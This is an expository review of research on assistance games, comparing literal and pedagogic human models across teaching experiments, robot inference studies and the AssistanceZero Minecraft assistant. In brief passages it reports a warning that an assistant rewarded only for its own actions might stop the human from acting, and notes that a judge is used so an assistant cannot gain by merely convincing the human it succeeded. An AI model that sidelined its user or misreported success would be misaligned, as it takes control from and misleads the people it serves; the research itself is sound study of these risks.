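Lazarski and Fisac call a game action-separable, at a given state and belief, if it meets their two conditions for a joint optimum: the pedagogic human's best actions differ for every goal, and they cost the team nothing. In symbols, the second condition is that each of her best actions a^H for goal θ satisfies

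max_a^R Q*(s, a^H, a^R; θ) = V*(s; θ).

Q* is the same value as in the pedagogic human's formula, and V* is the most the players could earn if both knew the goal from the start. In the building task, V* is 2 for either shape. Two side blocks earn 2 for the wide shape, and a top block followed by a side block earns 2 for the tall shape.

These conditions make the pair optimal for the rest of the game, however long, because the players face an ordinary MDP once both know the goal. QMDP's assumption that uncertainty ends after one step is therefore correct in these games.

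Lazarski and Fisac turn the two conditions into an algorithm called Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response (PPBR). For the current state and belief, it

1. finds the literal human's best actions for each goal;
2. calculates the literal robot's belief after each human action, and the probability of each of its responses if it sometimes makes mistakes;
3. uses these responses to find the pedagogic human's best actions for each goal;
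4. stops and reports failure if two goals share one of these actions, or if any of the actions costs the team reward;
5. otherwise returns a table that matches each teaching action to its goal.

The robot looks up the goal for the human's action in the table, then does what is best for that goal. The running time is O(|Θ| · |A^H| · |A^R|), the time needed to check the two conditions. This excludes computing the values for a known goal, which requires solving ordinary MDPs for each goal but is still far less work than planning over beliefs.

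### How few games qualify

Every goal needs at least one teaching action of its own, so an action-separable game can't have more goals than the human has actions. The human has two possible moves in the building task, so it allows only two shapes. The task isn't action-separable at the start, because both shapes start with the same block. The algorithm would report failure at that point and succeed only once two blocks are in place.

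Having enough actions does not guarantee success either. The game with the red and blue buttons has an action for each goal, but reasoning that starts from a literal human gives no basis for choosing between the game's conventions. In the paperclip game, this reasoning fails because teaching slightly reduces the reward. The games in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' hardness proof use actions that only send signals, and there are too few signals for each goal to have its own. PPBR reports failure on such games, so its speed doesn't contradict their result.

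Lazarski and Fisac tested the method without human participants, by calculating the two robots' beliefs in the building task for a range of starting beliefs and values of β. *Help me help you* (Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) provides some evidence about people from a similar game. Eighty pairs each played ten rounds online with coloured blocks. One player knew which of 48 goals the pair had to reach, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C. The other could move a block or pass.

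Some first moves brought players equally close to their goal but revealed different amounts about what it was. In one layout, moving a blue block to room C was consistent with six possible goals, while uncovering a buried blue block was consistent with twelve. Players' useful first moves ruled out significantly more goals than randomly chosen useful moves would have, although nobody had told the players to teach. This supports the idea that people break ties in favour of informative actions. But even the more informative move in that layout left the helper with six possible goals.

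The helpers in that experiment passed on more than 40% of their first turns, but the robot in the building task has to place a block. If it could pass, the human would add the last block herself and get the right shape. With q = 0.2, a literal robot that has seen a side block expects a reward of 4/3 from putting its own block on top. Passing would earn 2 minus the penalty for the delay, so it would be better to pass if the penalty were less than 2/3. The literal robot's failure therefore also depends on its having to place a block immediately.

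A pragmatic robot also can't be steered towards a goal that isn't on its list. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, give the example of a person who pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to her. The robot has no concept of distance from people, but it notices that the push also brought the arm nearer the table, and wrongly learns to stay low. To prevent this, the researchers had the robot estimate how efficient the push was:

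β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on everything the robot keeps track of, and k is the number of dimensions of the push. If k = 7 and a squared effort of 9 would have been enough, a push with a squared effort of 10 gives 3.5, and a push with 25 gives about 0.2. A low value suggests that the person was correcting something the robot doesn't keep track of, so the robot learns little from the push. In a study with people and a real robot arm, this method reduced unintended learning.

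### What the pragmatic robot earns with a literal human

Lazarski and Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot gives the human more control even if its model of her is wrong. Lazarski's thesis on the same results, *One Step to Alignment* (2026), calls the robot "corrigible by design". Neither work calculates the robot's reward with a literal human, but one can work it out from the rewards in the building task.

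Suppose q is below 1/3 and is the true share of people who want the wide shape. The literal robot always ends up with the tall shape, so it earns 2(1 − q) on average with either kind of human. With a pedagogic human, the pragmatic robot always gets the right shape and earns 2, which is 2q more than the literal robot. With a literal human, the pragmatic robot is always right when she wants the wide shape, but only half the time when she wants the tall one, because she adds a side block the other half of the time and the robot takes this as a request for the wide shape. It then earns 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q on average, which is 1 − 3q less than the literal robot.

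The pragmatic robot is therefore better on average only if the probability that the human is pedagogic exceeds

(1 − 3q) / (1 − q).

| q | Literal robot, either human | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human | Pragmatic robot, literal human | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.1 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.3 | 14% |

If q is above 1/3, the literal robot also answers a side block with a side block, so the two robots behave the same way. A robot that allows for both kinds of human would switch from the literal robot's behaviour to the pragmatic robot's exactly at the break-even probability.

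For a rough comparison with real people, Milli and Dragan found that the pedagogic model fit better for 70% of people who knew that a learner would see their demonstration, and for about 10% of people who were only doing the task. If these proportions held in the building task, the pragmatic robot would be better for people who knew they were teaching if q were above about 0.13, and for people who were only doing the task if q were above about 0.31.

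Lazarski and Fisac are right that the pragmatic robot gives the human more control in this task. She can get either shape from it, but only one from the literal robot when q is below 1/3. This is true for any kind of human, because control is about which shapes she could get. But her reward depends on what she actually does. A literal human who wants the tall shape could get it every time from the pragmatic robot by putting her block on top, but she has no reason to know this, so she gets the wrong shape half the time.

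The extra control is more useful if people work with the robot repeatedly, because they can learn that a top block always produces the tall shape. Someone who wants the wide shape would learn nothing useful from working repeatedly with the literal robot.

It is also worth more if the robot's initial belief is wrong. Suppose the designer sets q to 0.1, but half of all users want the wide shape. The literal robot earns only 1 on average, while the pragmatic robot earns 1.5 with literal humans and 2 with pedagogic ones. More generally, if the designer sets q below 1/3 but the true share is above 1/3, the pragmatic robot does better with both kinds of human. The payoff ranking doesn't cover this case because it assumes each robot starts with the right probabilities for the goals.

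## What experiments with people found

The payoff ranking assumes that people who try to teach a literal robot do at least as well with it as people who don't, and that the pragmatic robot has an accurate model of how people teach. Much of the evidence on both points comes from one set of demonstrations by 58 people, which researchers have analysed several times.

### Showing and doing

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people doing a task with people showing someone else how to do it. In the first of two experiments, 60 people recruited online moved across a grid towards one of three goals. The doing group earned a bonus for reaching the goals. The showing group's bonus depended on how well a partner performed after seeing their moves, when the partner didn't know where the goal was.

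One goal was up and to the right of the start, and another was at the lower right. Someone heading for the upper goal could go right first, which fits both goals, or up first, which fits only the upper one. Reaching the goal would reveal it either way, but when routes differed in how much they revealed, the showing group still took the more revealing one in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the doing group.

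The second experiment used a reward function that a learner could apply elsewhere. The grid had a yellow goal tile worth 10 points, white tiles that were always safe, and orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each of the three colours was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. After some practice, another 60 participants crossed the grid once for each reward function, knowing each time which colours were safe. Each point earned them two cents. The researchers told the showing group that another person would watch their moves, without seeing the points, and then cross a different grid. Participants in the showing group would receive that person's points as an extra bonus.

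After two exclusions, each group had 29 people. The doing group took efficient routes. The showing group made detours over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones would have done, and went back and forth between them:

| Average | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of colours visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of tiles that were coloured, after the first coloured one | 82% | 87% |
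| Returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

The two groups earned about the same number of points because extra steps didn't reduce their scores. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much reward people would give up to teach.

In one experiment from the later paper *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), players lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile, but green tiles sometimes let them jump over a red one. A player could show what green tiles do by making unnecessary jumps, or by attempting a jump that might fail. In the model that best predicted people's behaviour, the teacher expects the learner to work out what she was trying to do, even if the jump fails. This suggests that people will give up some points or risk failure to teach.

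In all these experiments, people gave their demonstrations beforehand and for another person. Nobody was helping them with the task at the time.

### Why people go back and forth

*Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) explains why a teacher would visit an orange tile a second time, which would be pointless if the first visit had already proved that orange was safe. In its model, which Milli and Dragan later used, the teacher values her own reward plus κ times the increase in a literal learner's belief in the truth.

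The model's behaviour depends on how reliable the imagined learner assumes people are. Ho and colleagues chose parameters that made the simulated routes resemble real ones, and their learner assumes a reliability, β, of only 1/3. At that value, a penalty of 2 points makes a step about half as attractive, since exp(−2/3) is about 0.51. Each visit to an orange tile therefore nearly doubles the learner's odds that orange is safe.

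The researchers used a β of 12.5 for people who were just doing the task. A learner who expected such careful behaviour would treat a single unnecessary visit to a coloured tile as proof, so the teacher would have no reason to return. The model therefore reproduces people's repetition by assuming that they imagine a learner who expects many mistakes. Lazarski and Fisac's method also depends on an assumption about the learner that people imagine, but that assumption concerns the learner's own mistakes. The researchers did not ask people what they imagined in either case.

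In 2020, Ho and colleagues tested whether the showing group had just moved more randomly than the doing group. They fitted two models to each person, one that plans only for reward and one that also plans for the learner's belief. The reward-only model, which could behave as randomly as the data required, fitted the doing group adequately, but the model that also plans for the learner's belief fitted the showing group far better.

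### What learners gained

Teaching helped even an algorithm that did not account for it. When Ho and colleagues gave the 2016 demonstrations to a standard IRL algorithm, it recovered the reward function more accurately from the showing group than from the doing group. This fits the payoff ranking's assumption about people who try to teach a literal robot. The algorithm was also quite different from the learner in the model of teaching. It searched over continuous rewards for each colour, whereas the modelled learner chose among eight possibilities.

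The 2018 study tested human learners by showing each of the 464 demonstrations to four new participants, who said which colours they thought were safe. Two of the four also learned that the demonstrator knew someone was watching and was trying to teach.

Demonstrations from the showing group multiplied learners' odds of a correct answer by about 1.5. Knowing that the demonstrator was trying to teach multiplied the odds by about 1.14. For a learner who would otherwise be right 80% of the time, the first effect raises accuracy to about 86% and the second to about 82%. The demonstrator's behavior therefore affected accuracy more than the learner's interpretation of it, as in Malik and colleagues' simulations.

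Half of the learners who expected teaching were watching someone from the doing group. According to the theorem, a robot that makes this mistake does no better than a literal robot and may do worse. The study found no sign that people did worse, since the benefit of expecting a teacher did not differ significantly between the two kinds of demonstration. Perhaps the instruction made people pay closer attention, or they drew more cautious conclusions than the pragmatic robot does.

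### Giving the demonstrations to two robots

Milli and Dragan gave the demonstrations from the tile experiment to a literal robot and a pragmatic robot. Both started with equal belief in the eight reward functions, updated that belief after every step and finally guessed the most probable one. A guess counted as correct only if it was right about all three colours. From most to least accurate, the pairs were:

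1. the literal robot with the showing group;
2. the pragmatic robot with the showing group;
3. the literal robot with the doing group;
4. the pragmatic robot with the doing group.

The payoff ranking reverses the first two pairs, placing the literal robot above the pragmatic robot with people who teach. The difference was not statistically significant, so it does not establish that the literal robot is better with such people. But the result gives a designer no reason to prefer the pragmatic robot, which had no advantage even under the conditions it was designed for. The gap between the first and last pairs was significant, although those pairs differ in both the robot and the people.

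The pragmatic robot did beat the literal one when Milli and Dragan replaced the showing group with simulated humans who followed the pedagogic model, so the problem was that real teachers differed from the model.

The result may also depend on how one scores the robots. In 2020, Ho and colleagues ran literal and pragmatic observer models on the same demonstrations and measured the average probability the models assigned to the right answer for each colour. They reported that the models showed a pattern similar to that of the human learners, who did slightly better when they expected a teacher. A robot that is right about two colours and wrong about the third can score quite well on this measure, but it fails completely on Milli and Dragan's.

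### Teachers who only sometimes teach

Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the showing group weren't teaching, or were teaching only part of the time, so they compared how well the two models fitted each person. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the doing group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the showing group.

They then simulated two kinds of mixture. In one, each demonstration is either wholly pedagogic or wholly literal. In the other, the human chooses afresh at every step, following the pedagogic model with probability α and the literal model otherwise:

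π_mix(a | s, θ) = α · π_ped(a | s, θ) + (1 − α) · π_lit(a | s, θ).

An α of 0.5 best fitted the showing group as a whole, but even an α of 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than either pure model.

A likely reason is that a pure model can give an action a probability near zero, which sharply worsens the measured fit if a person takes that action. If the pedagogic model gives an action a probability of one in a million and the literal model gives it 0.2, a mixture with α = 0.99 gives it about 0.002, which is 2,000 times the pedagogic model's probability. For any other action, the mixture's probability is at most 1% lower than the pedagogic model's. A few surprising actions can therefore make a slight mixture fit much better, even if the person was teaching nearly all the time.

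The best α also varied a lot between people, with many close to one extreme or the other. Milli and Dragan simulated how this would affect the pragmatic robot:

| Simulated teachers | Pragmatic robot's accuracy |
|---|---|
| all follow the pedagogic model | about 100% |
| 70% of demonstrations are pedagogic, 30% literal | 90% |
| everyone has α = 0.5 | 97% |
| each person has their own α | 90% |

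The literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. The second row implies that the pragmatic robot was right about only two-thirds of the literal demonstrations, because 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 67% is about 90%. The last two rows show that differences between people reduced accuracy more than the average amount of teaching did. Someone who teaches on half of her steps probably still visits most of the safe colours, but someone who never teaches may skip them, and the pragmatic robot then takes the skipped colours to be dangerous.

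This explains only part of the result. Even at 90%, the pragmatic robot would have beaten the literal robot, but with real people it did not. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in other ways, and that these departures harm the literal robot's performance less. They could not identify what these departures are.

In the first experiment from 2016, the model predicted no difference between the two groups when the goal was at the lower right. But people in the showing group swerved on the way more often, in an average of 0.83 trials compared with 0.26 in the other group. Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants wanted to make the final move towards the goal look more deliberate. A robot that expected only the model's kind of teaching could misread such a detour.

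### Why the better model did not help

Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot the mixture, which predicted people's steps much better, but the robot's accuracy did not improve. In their example with two goals and nine observations, the model that predicts worse also guesses the goal correctly more often, which is the measure used in the tile experiment. The two models disagree about the goal only after the second demonstration, which appears once with the first goal and twice with the second. The model that predicts better then gives each goal a probability of 1/2 and guesses at random, so it averages seven and a half correct guesses out of nine. The model that predicts worse gives the second goal a probability of 2/3 and always guesses it, so it gets eight right.

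That example depends on the robot having the wrong prior. A wrong prior can't explain the problem in the tile experiment, because everyone demonstrated all eight reward functions, which made equal starting beliefs correct. The mixture may have improved predictions of steps that reveal little about the colours, such as the order in which someone crosses white tiles. A designer choosing between models could instead fit them directly to the accuracy of the inferred goals. Milli and Dragan note that this is a harder optimization problem, because the probability of each goal depends on the model's predictions for all the others.

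### Cooking with a robot

In a pilot study by Malik and colleagues, people acted during the task instead of giving demonstrations beforehand. Twelve participants played a version of the cooking game with a virtual robot on a screen. The game had three ingredients, two to five possible recipes, and two steps. The robot moved first at each step, and the person saw its move before choosing. Nobody could finish a recipe alone, so the person had to use each choice both to advance the dish and to show the robot which dish it was.

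Each participant played four games with a robot trained on the solution to the assistance game, which assumes the person is teaching, and four with a robot trained by standard IRL, which does not. The researchers called the first a "student" and the second an "observer", and told participants which was which.

Averaged over all the games, the student robot was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08). The two robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, but the student robot did significantly better with five. Ten of the twelve people preferred the student robot, nine found it easier to work with, and one said it made him feel more "understood".

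Many participants said they behaved similarly with both robots. One described choosing ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible, whichever robot she was working with. If most people did this, the study paired both the pragmatic and the literal robot with the same pedagogic humans, and its result matches the theorem's prediction that the pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal one.

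This result differs from the one with coloured tiles, possibly because the game is so short. The robot sees one human action, out of four, before its last move. This gives people few ways to depart from the model, whereas on a path across a grid they can do so at every step.

The evidence is thin. The five-recipe comparison has only 12 games per robot. Ten participants had a technical background, and the names "student" and "observer" may have influenced their ratings. The researchers also told people which robot expected teaching, so the pilot can't show how a pragmatic robot would do with people who don't know they should teach. Nobody told the players in Kumar and Steyvers' block game to teach, so it is better evidence that people choose informative actions during a shared task, but the helper was another person. Later studies, including Laidlaw and colleagues' study in Minecraft, tested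 an assistant in a longer task.

### Robots that help people teach

Milli and Dragan suggest that designers might do better to help people teach than to build robots with more elaborate assumptions about them. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) tried this in *What Do You Think I Think?*. They asked 30 people to teach a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. People taught one card at a time, and the learner commented after each card. The participants gave no demonstrations beforehand, and there was no joint task.

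Each card has a colour, a fill, a number and a shape, with three possibilities for each. A rule uses one of these features and assigns one of its values to each bin, such as red to the first and blue to the second. Cards with the third value can go in either. There are therefore 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible rules.

Some cards teach much more than others. If the teacher puts a red card in the first bin, that eliminates the 8 rules that would have put it in the second. Another red card with the same fill, number and shape eliminates no more rules, while one that differs in all three eliminates another 6. Callaghan and colleagues expected people to concentrate on the values named in the rule, forget to rule out the other features, and misjudge what the learner already knew.

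Their learner therefore tracks both its belief about the rule and its estimate of what the teacher thinks it believes. The researchers model this as an interactive POMDP, a POMDP whose hidden state includes a model of another agent. They use it only to update beliefs and don't solve it for an optimal policy, which would take far more computation. If the teacher seems mistaken about what the learner knows, the learner says so. For example, it might say that she seems to be teaching it that shape matters, but that the feature could still be colour.

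Callaghan and colleagues compared this learner with two that had no model of the teacher's beliefs. Both could also make two comments at once, but only about their own uncertainty. One did so when the full model would have detected a mistake, and the other at random times. The researchers measured how informative each card was relative to the best card the teacher could have chosen.

After the learner had made two comments, people chose significantly more informative cards with the full model than with either of the other two learners. People also taught better when the extra comments came in response to a suspected mistake than when they came at random. They needed somewhat fewer cards with the full model, but the overall difference between the three learners was only marginally significant, and teaching took about as long with each. Participants rated the full model's comments as more useful,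 but many could not tell the learners apart.

The joint optimum assumes that the human can keep track of the robot's belief. These results suggest that people may need help with this even when there are only 24 possible goals and the learner comments on every card. A pragmatic robot that assumed people always knew what it believed would probably infer too much from a redundant card.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes another way to guide a teacher. People taught a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee by moving the arm by hand. They knew that it should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table and avoid people and electronics, but the robot was missing one of these requirements. Before each demonstration, it either showed how it would currently move or explained which part of the task it didn't understand. The researchers asked people to concentrate on just that part.

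The robot needs to interpret the demonstration as a response to this request, because someone concentrating on keeping the arm away from a laptop may let the mug tilt. A literal robot that treated her movement as a complete example of good behaviour could conclude that tilting doesn't matter.

### Teaching by other means

In most of these studies, the researchers decided in advance how people could teach. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) instead asked 34 people to describe in their own words how they would help a robot learn. Participants answered after each of six videos, which showed two robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. One robot was learning to clean a room without hitting the furniture, and the other to push a box of medication across a table. Participants did not act during the task or give demonstrations.

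The 204 answers contained five kinds of teaching: praise or criticism, corrections, demonstrations, information about the task, and deliberately doing nothing. The literal and pedagogic models in the tile experiment cover only demonstrations. Many people wanted to give the robot a map, tell it where the furniture was, or make the target easier to see.

A robot could easily misinterpret some of the answers. People often judged a robot by how much it had improved, so they might praise a movement that was still poor. A robot that took the praise as a sign of high reward would learn to repeat the movement. Others said they would leave a robot alone once it was doing well, to let it practise or to see whether it had really learned. They would be waiting for a different reason than the human in Malik and colleagues' cooking solution, who waits to signal that the robot should make a sandwich.

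The participants only imagined teaching, so they might act differently with a real robot. One researcher also did most of the categorizing of their answers, although colleagues reviewed it. Still, the variety of answers suggests that a robot may have to work out whether a person is teaching and, if so, in what way.

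## Planning at scale with a human model learned from data

A designer who can't predict how people will teach can record people working with a helper and fit a model to their behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in 2025 in a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. Their method, AssistanceZero, fixes a human model and searches for the robot's best response to it, so it solves an assistance POMDP.

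### A house the assistant can't see

In the game, a human and an assistant build a house out of Minecraft blocks on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Each position is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. The human sees a transparent blueprint of the finished house, while the assistant sees only the blocks already in place and what the human does. At each step, both players can wait, move, place a block or break one. Counting every position and kind of block, there are over 20,000 actions, although only a few are possible at any moment. The houses come from an earlier project in which people built whatever house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues set some aside to test the assistant on houses it had never seen.

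The reward for one step is

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ),

where d is the smallest number of blocks the players would have to place or break to turn the current structure into the house. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, but it describes a correct action as earning 1 and an incorrect one as losing 1.) Breaking a wrong block earns back the point it lost, so a mistake that someone repairs costs only the delay. With the discount factor of 0.95 used in training, a wrong block that stands for ten steps costs about 0.4. Mistakes in the cooking game are permanent.

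### Why PPO learned to do almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It plays many games and makes an action more likely if the reward that followed was higher than expected. PPO easily learned to build a house it could see, but when the house was hidden, it learned to build almost nothing.

A block that has probability p of being right earns the assistant 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only if p is above 1/2. At the start of training the assistant can't predict the house, so most of its blocks are wrong, and it most readily learns to leave blocks alone. The reward is also noisy, because it depends partly on what the human does and because even a sensible guess is sometimes wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues believe PPO fails because it has to learn from this reward alone both how to predict the house and how to act on the prediction.

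Two changes helped a little: counting only the reward from the assistant's own actions, and adding a training signal for choosing the right kind of block. With the first change, PPO no longer solves the assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this change could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by doing the work itself and stopping the human from acting.

They tested each assistant in 1,000 games on unfamiliar houses, with the same simulated human it had trained with. The table counts the blocks that the human placed or broke:

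| Assistant | House completed | Built by the assistant | Human's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.8% | – | 200 |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 0.0% | 203 |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 2.2% | 200 |
| … rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 3.5% | 200 |
| … with the extra training signal as well | 74.1% | 7.2% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 27.0% | 158 |

### Separating prediction from action

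AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero can calculate exactly what each move leads to. An assistant can't, because the human's next action and the reward both depend on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict them. Its network takes in the history of the game and has four outputs:

- a policy, which gives a probability for each action the assistant might take;
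- a value, which estimates the future reward;
- a goal prediction, which gives the probability of each kind of block at each position in the finished house;
- a prediction of the human's next action.

The goal prediction replaces the belief. A full belief would need a probability for every possible house, while the prediction needs only 11,000 numbers, ten for each of the 1,100 positions. These are enough to calculate the expected reward because the distance d is a sum over positions. The prediction leaves out how positions depend on each other, such as whether two walls match. But the network makes a new prediction after every action, so placing brick in one wall can raise the predicted probability of brick in the other.

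The search resembles POMCP, with the network's predictions in place of a simulator. At history h, it picks the assistant action a with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √(Σ_b N(h, b)) / (1 + N(h, a)).

Q is the average return so far, N is the number of visits, and π is the network's policy, which directs the search towards promising actions. The search then draws a human action from the network's prediction and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted goals. When it reaches a new history, it uses the network's value estimate instead of playing out the rest of the game.

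The search scores the two players' actions with different predictions of the house. When the human places a brick, her action is evidence that the house has a brick there, so the search scores it with the prediction made after it. The assistant's action gives no evidence about the house, so the search can score it with the earlier prediction, which makes the estimate less noisy.

During training, the assistant plays 256 games in parallel and runs 100 simulated searches before each action. The network then learns by reducing

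λ₁ · D_KL(π_search ‖ π) + λ₂ · (V − G)² − λ₃ · log p(θ | h) + λ₄ · D_KL(p(θ | h) ‖ p_old(θ)) − λ₅ · log p(a^H | h).

The first term moves the policy towards the actions that the search preferred, and the second moves the value V towards G, the discounted reward that followed. The third and fifth terms train the predictions of the house and of the human's action. The fourth keeps the goal prediction close to the one the network made when it played the game. Without this term, the network tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. In a smaller test, dropping the term cut the assistant's share of the house from 25% to 18%, though each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points. Removing the network's memory cut the share to about zero.

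The assumption about the human affects the network through the third term. Over many simulated games, this term is lowest when the network's prediction for each position matches what Bayes' rule would give for that simulated human. The network learns from examples what the human's actions imply about the house, so nobody has to calculate the belief.

AssistanceZero did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off search during testing and used only the network's policy, so its advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during play.

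### Eight models of the human

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) had already shown how badly an assistant can do if it trains with the wrong partner. It used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players cook and deliver onion soup. Both players know the goal, so the game tests coordination but not inference about what the human wants. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies but much worse with a model that imitated people. In a kitchen with two pots, one such agent used only the top pot and waited for the human to deliver soup from it while the human was filling the other.

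Carroll and colleagues also recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, fitted an imitation model to some of them, and trained an agent with that model. With 60 real players, this agent scored significantly higher overall than the agents trained with other agents. It was clearly ahead in three of the five kitchens and about level in the other two. Training with an imperfect model of people was better than training without one, but a planning algorithm that relied on the model got stuck in loops when its partner didn't behave as the model predicted.

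Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models for the Minecraft game. Two models, one trained with PPO and the other with AlphaZero, learned to build houses alone for the highest reward. The PPO model was approximately Boltzmann-rational. Three others learned to imitate people from 18 games played by five people, with half the games played alone and half with an experienced Minecraft player as the helper. One of these models learned from the games played alone, one from the games with a helper and one from all 18.

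The last three models used piKL, which adds tree search to an imitation model. The imitation model proposes actions a person might take, and the search favours those that help build the house. The table shows how well some of the models predicted real people's actions and how fast they built alone. Cross-entropy is the average negative log of the probability a model gave to each action people took, so lower is better.

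| Human model | Cross-entropy, people alone | Cross-entropy, people with a helper | House built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| imitation, games alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% |
| imitation, games with a helper | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% |
| imitation, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| real people | – | – | 80% |

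The reward-based models predicted people's actions very badly. The PPO model's cross-entropy of 12.23 means it typically gave those actions a probability of about 5 in a million, compared with about 14% for piKL. The imitation models predicted well but built too slowly, probably because small errors led them into situations not in the recordings. piKL predicted almost as well and built at close to human speed.

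Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the two reward-based models produced the worst. The plain imitation model trained on all the games predicted people slightly better than piKL did, so this is another case where the better predictor did not produce the better assistant. However, six of the eight simulated humans came from the same 18 recordings, so the test favours assistants that suit the five people recorded.

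### The study with people

For the study with people, Laidlaw and colleagues used the assistant trained with the piKL model of all 18 games. They compared it with an assistant built the way companies often build language-model assistants. To build the comparison assistant, they first trained a network on 10,000 games to predict a simulated human's actions without access to the blueprint. They then trained it to imitate the expert helper in the recordings, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and tried 540 combinations of training settings for that stage.

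In simulation, the fine-tuned assistant built 3% of the house and AssistanceZero built 26%. The simulated human needed 245 actions alone, 241 with the fine-tuned assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero. But the fine-tuned assistant learned from only nine games of expert help, so the result doesn't show how it would do with as many examples as a language model gets. The researchers left out the usual next stage, in which people rate the assistant's behaviour, because a single step such as moving left is hard to judge.

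Sixteen people took part in the study. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then once under each of four conditions, in an order that varied between participants. They weren't told which assistant they had, and none of the assistants could see the blueprint. Their average ratings for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Assistant | Helpfulness | 90% confidence interval |
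|---|---|---|
| fine-tuned | 1.7 | ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | ± 0.4 |
| human expert | 4.0 | ± 0.5 |

People also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Many were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often broke the others.

### Neither literal nor pedagogic by assumption

A designer who fits the human model to recordings doesn't have to decide whether people are literal or pedagogic. If people with a helper start with the outline of the house because it shows the helper where to dig, the imitation model will do the same in simulated games, and the assistant's network will learn what an outline implies. The imitation model also has a memory, so it can represent a mixture of people who build in different ways, and the assistant can work out during a game which kind of person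 it is helping. Losey and O'Malley's robot did something similar with an explicit list of teaching strategies.

The recordings suggest that people behaved slightly differently when they had a helper. The imitation model trained on games with a helper assigned about 9% more probability to people's actions in such games than the model trained on games people played alone. People may have been teaching the helper, but they may also have left parts of the house to it or stopped to repair its mistakes.

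Several choices limit how much teaching the final human model could contain. In half of the recordings, the person had no helper to teach. In the other half, the helper was another person, and people may teach a program differently. The search in piKL also plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so it can't identify which actions would be informative, and any teaching has to come from the imitation part.

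Laidlaw and colleagues write that their assistant shows "emergent behaviors like understanding pragmatic communication". To illustrate its behaviour, Laidlaw and colleagues show three video clips:

- The assistant digs out a foundation after the human has outlined it.
- It carries on with a roof that the human has started.
- It has built a wall one block too high, and after the human breaks one of the extra blocks, it helps her break the rest.

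None of these requires a pedagogic human. A literal human also breaks a block that is in the wrong place, and since walls usually have level tops, a literal robot could conclude that the whole row is wrong. Clearer evidence of pedagogy would resemble the grass example, where the robot learns from the human avoiding an action that would have suited her equally well. The researchers didn't measure this. They trained separate assistants on models of people working alone and people working with a helper, which would make a natural comparison, but they tested those assistants only in simulation.

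The model also stays fixed while real people adapt. Carroll and colleagues noticed that players learned to keep out of the way of an agent that always delivered soup by the same route. The agent trained with the imitation model couldn't learn to exploit such changes, because its simulated partner never adapted. The Minecraft human model can react to the assistant during a game, in ways that appear in the recordings, but it never learns between games how this particular assistant will interpret its actions.

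Milli and Dragan's payoff ranking suggests that if people adapt in ways that improve the results, the team does at least as well as before, but the assistant is no longer the best response to them. Carroll and colleagues propose recording people working with the current agent, refitting the human model and retraining the agent. Repeating this would improve the human's and the robot's policies in turn, which can stop short of the joint optimum, as Hadfield-Menell's lava example shows. The Minecraft study can't show how far people would adapt, because each participant built only one house with each assistant.

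Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid a fixed human model by having both players learn, each with an algorithm they can run separately. But their guarantee requires the human to learn by the prescribed algorithm, which real people may not do.

### Assistance games in conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketched how to train a language model through an assistance game. The actions would be chat messages, and the goals would be written descriptions of tasks. A second language model would play the human, and a third would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The judge would see the task description, so the assistant would gain nothing by merely convincing the human that it had succeeded.

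Language models still have trouble working out what people want. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) took fully specified shopping, coding and professional tasks and made the requests ambiguous. On average, models recovered the intended task only 22% to 32% of the time. They often acted too early or asked unhelpful questions. Further training improved them, but people were still better at resolving the ambiguity.

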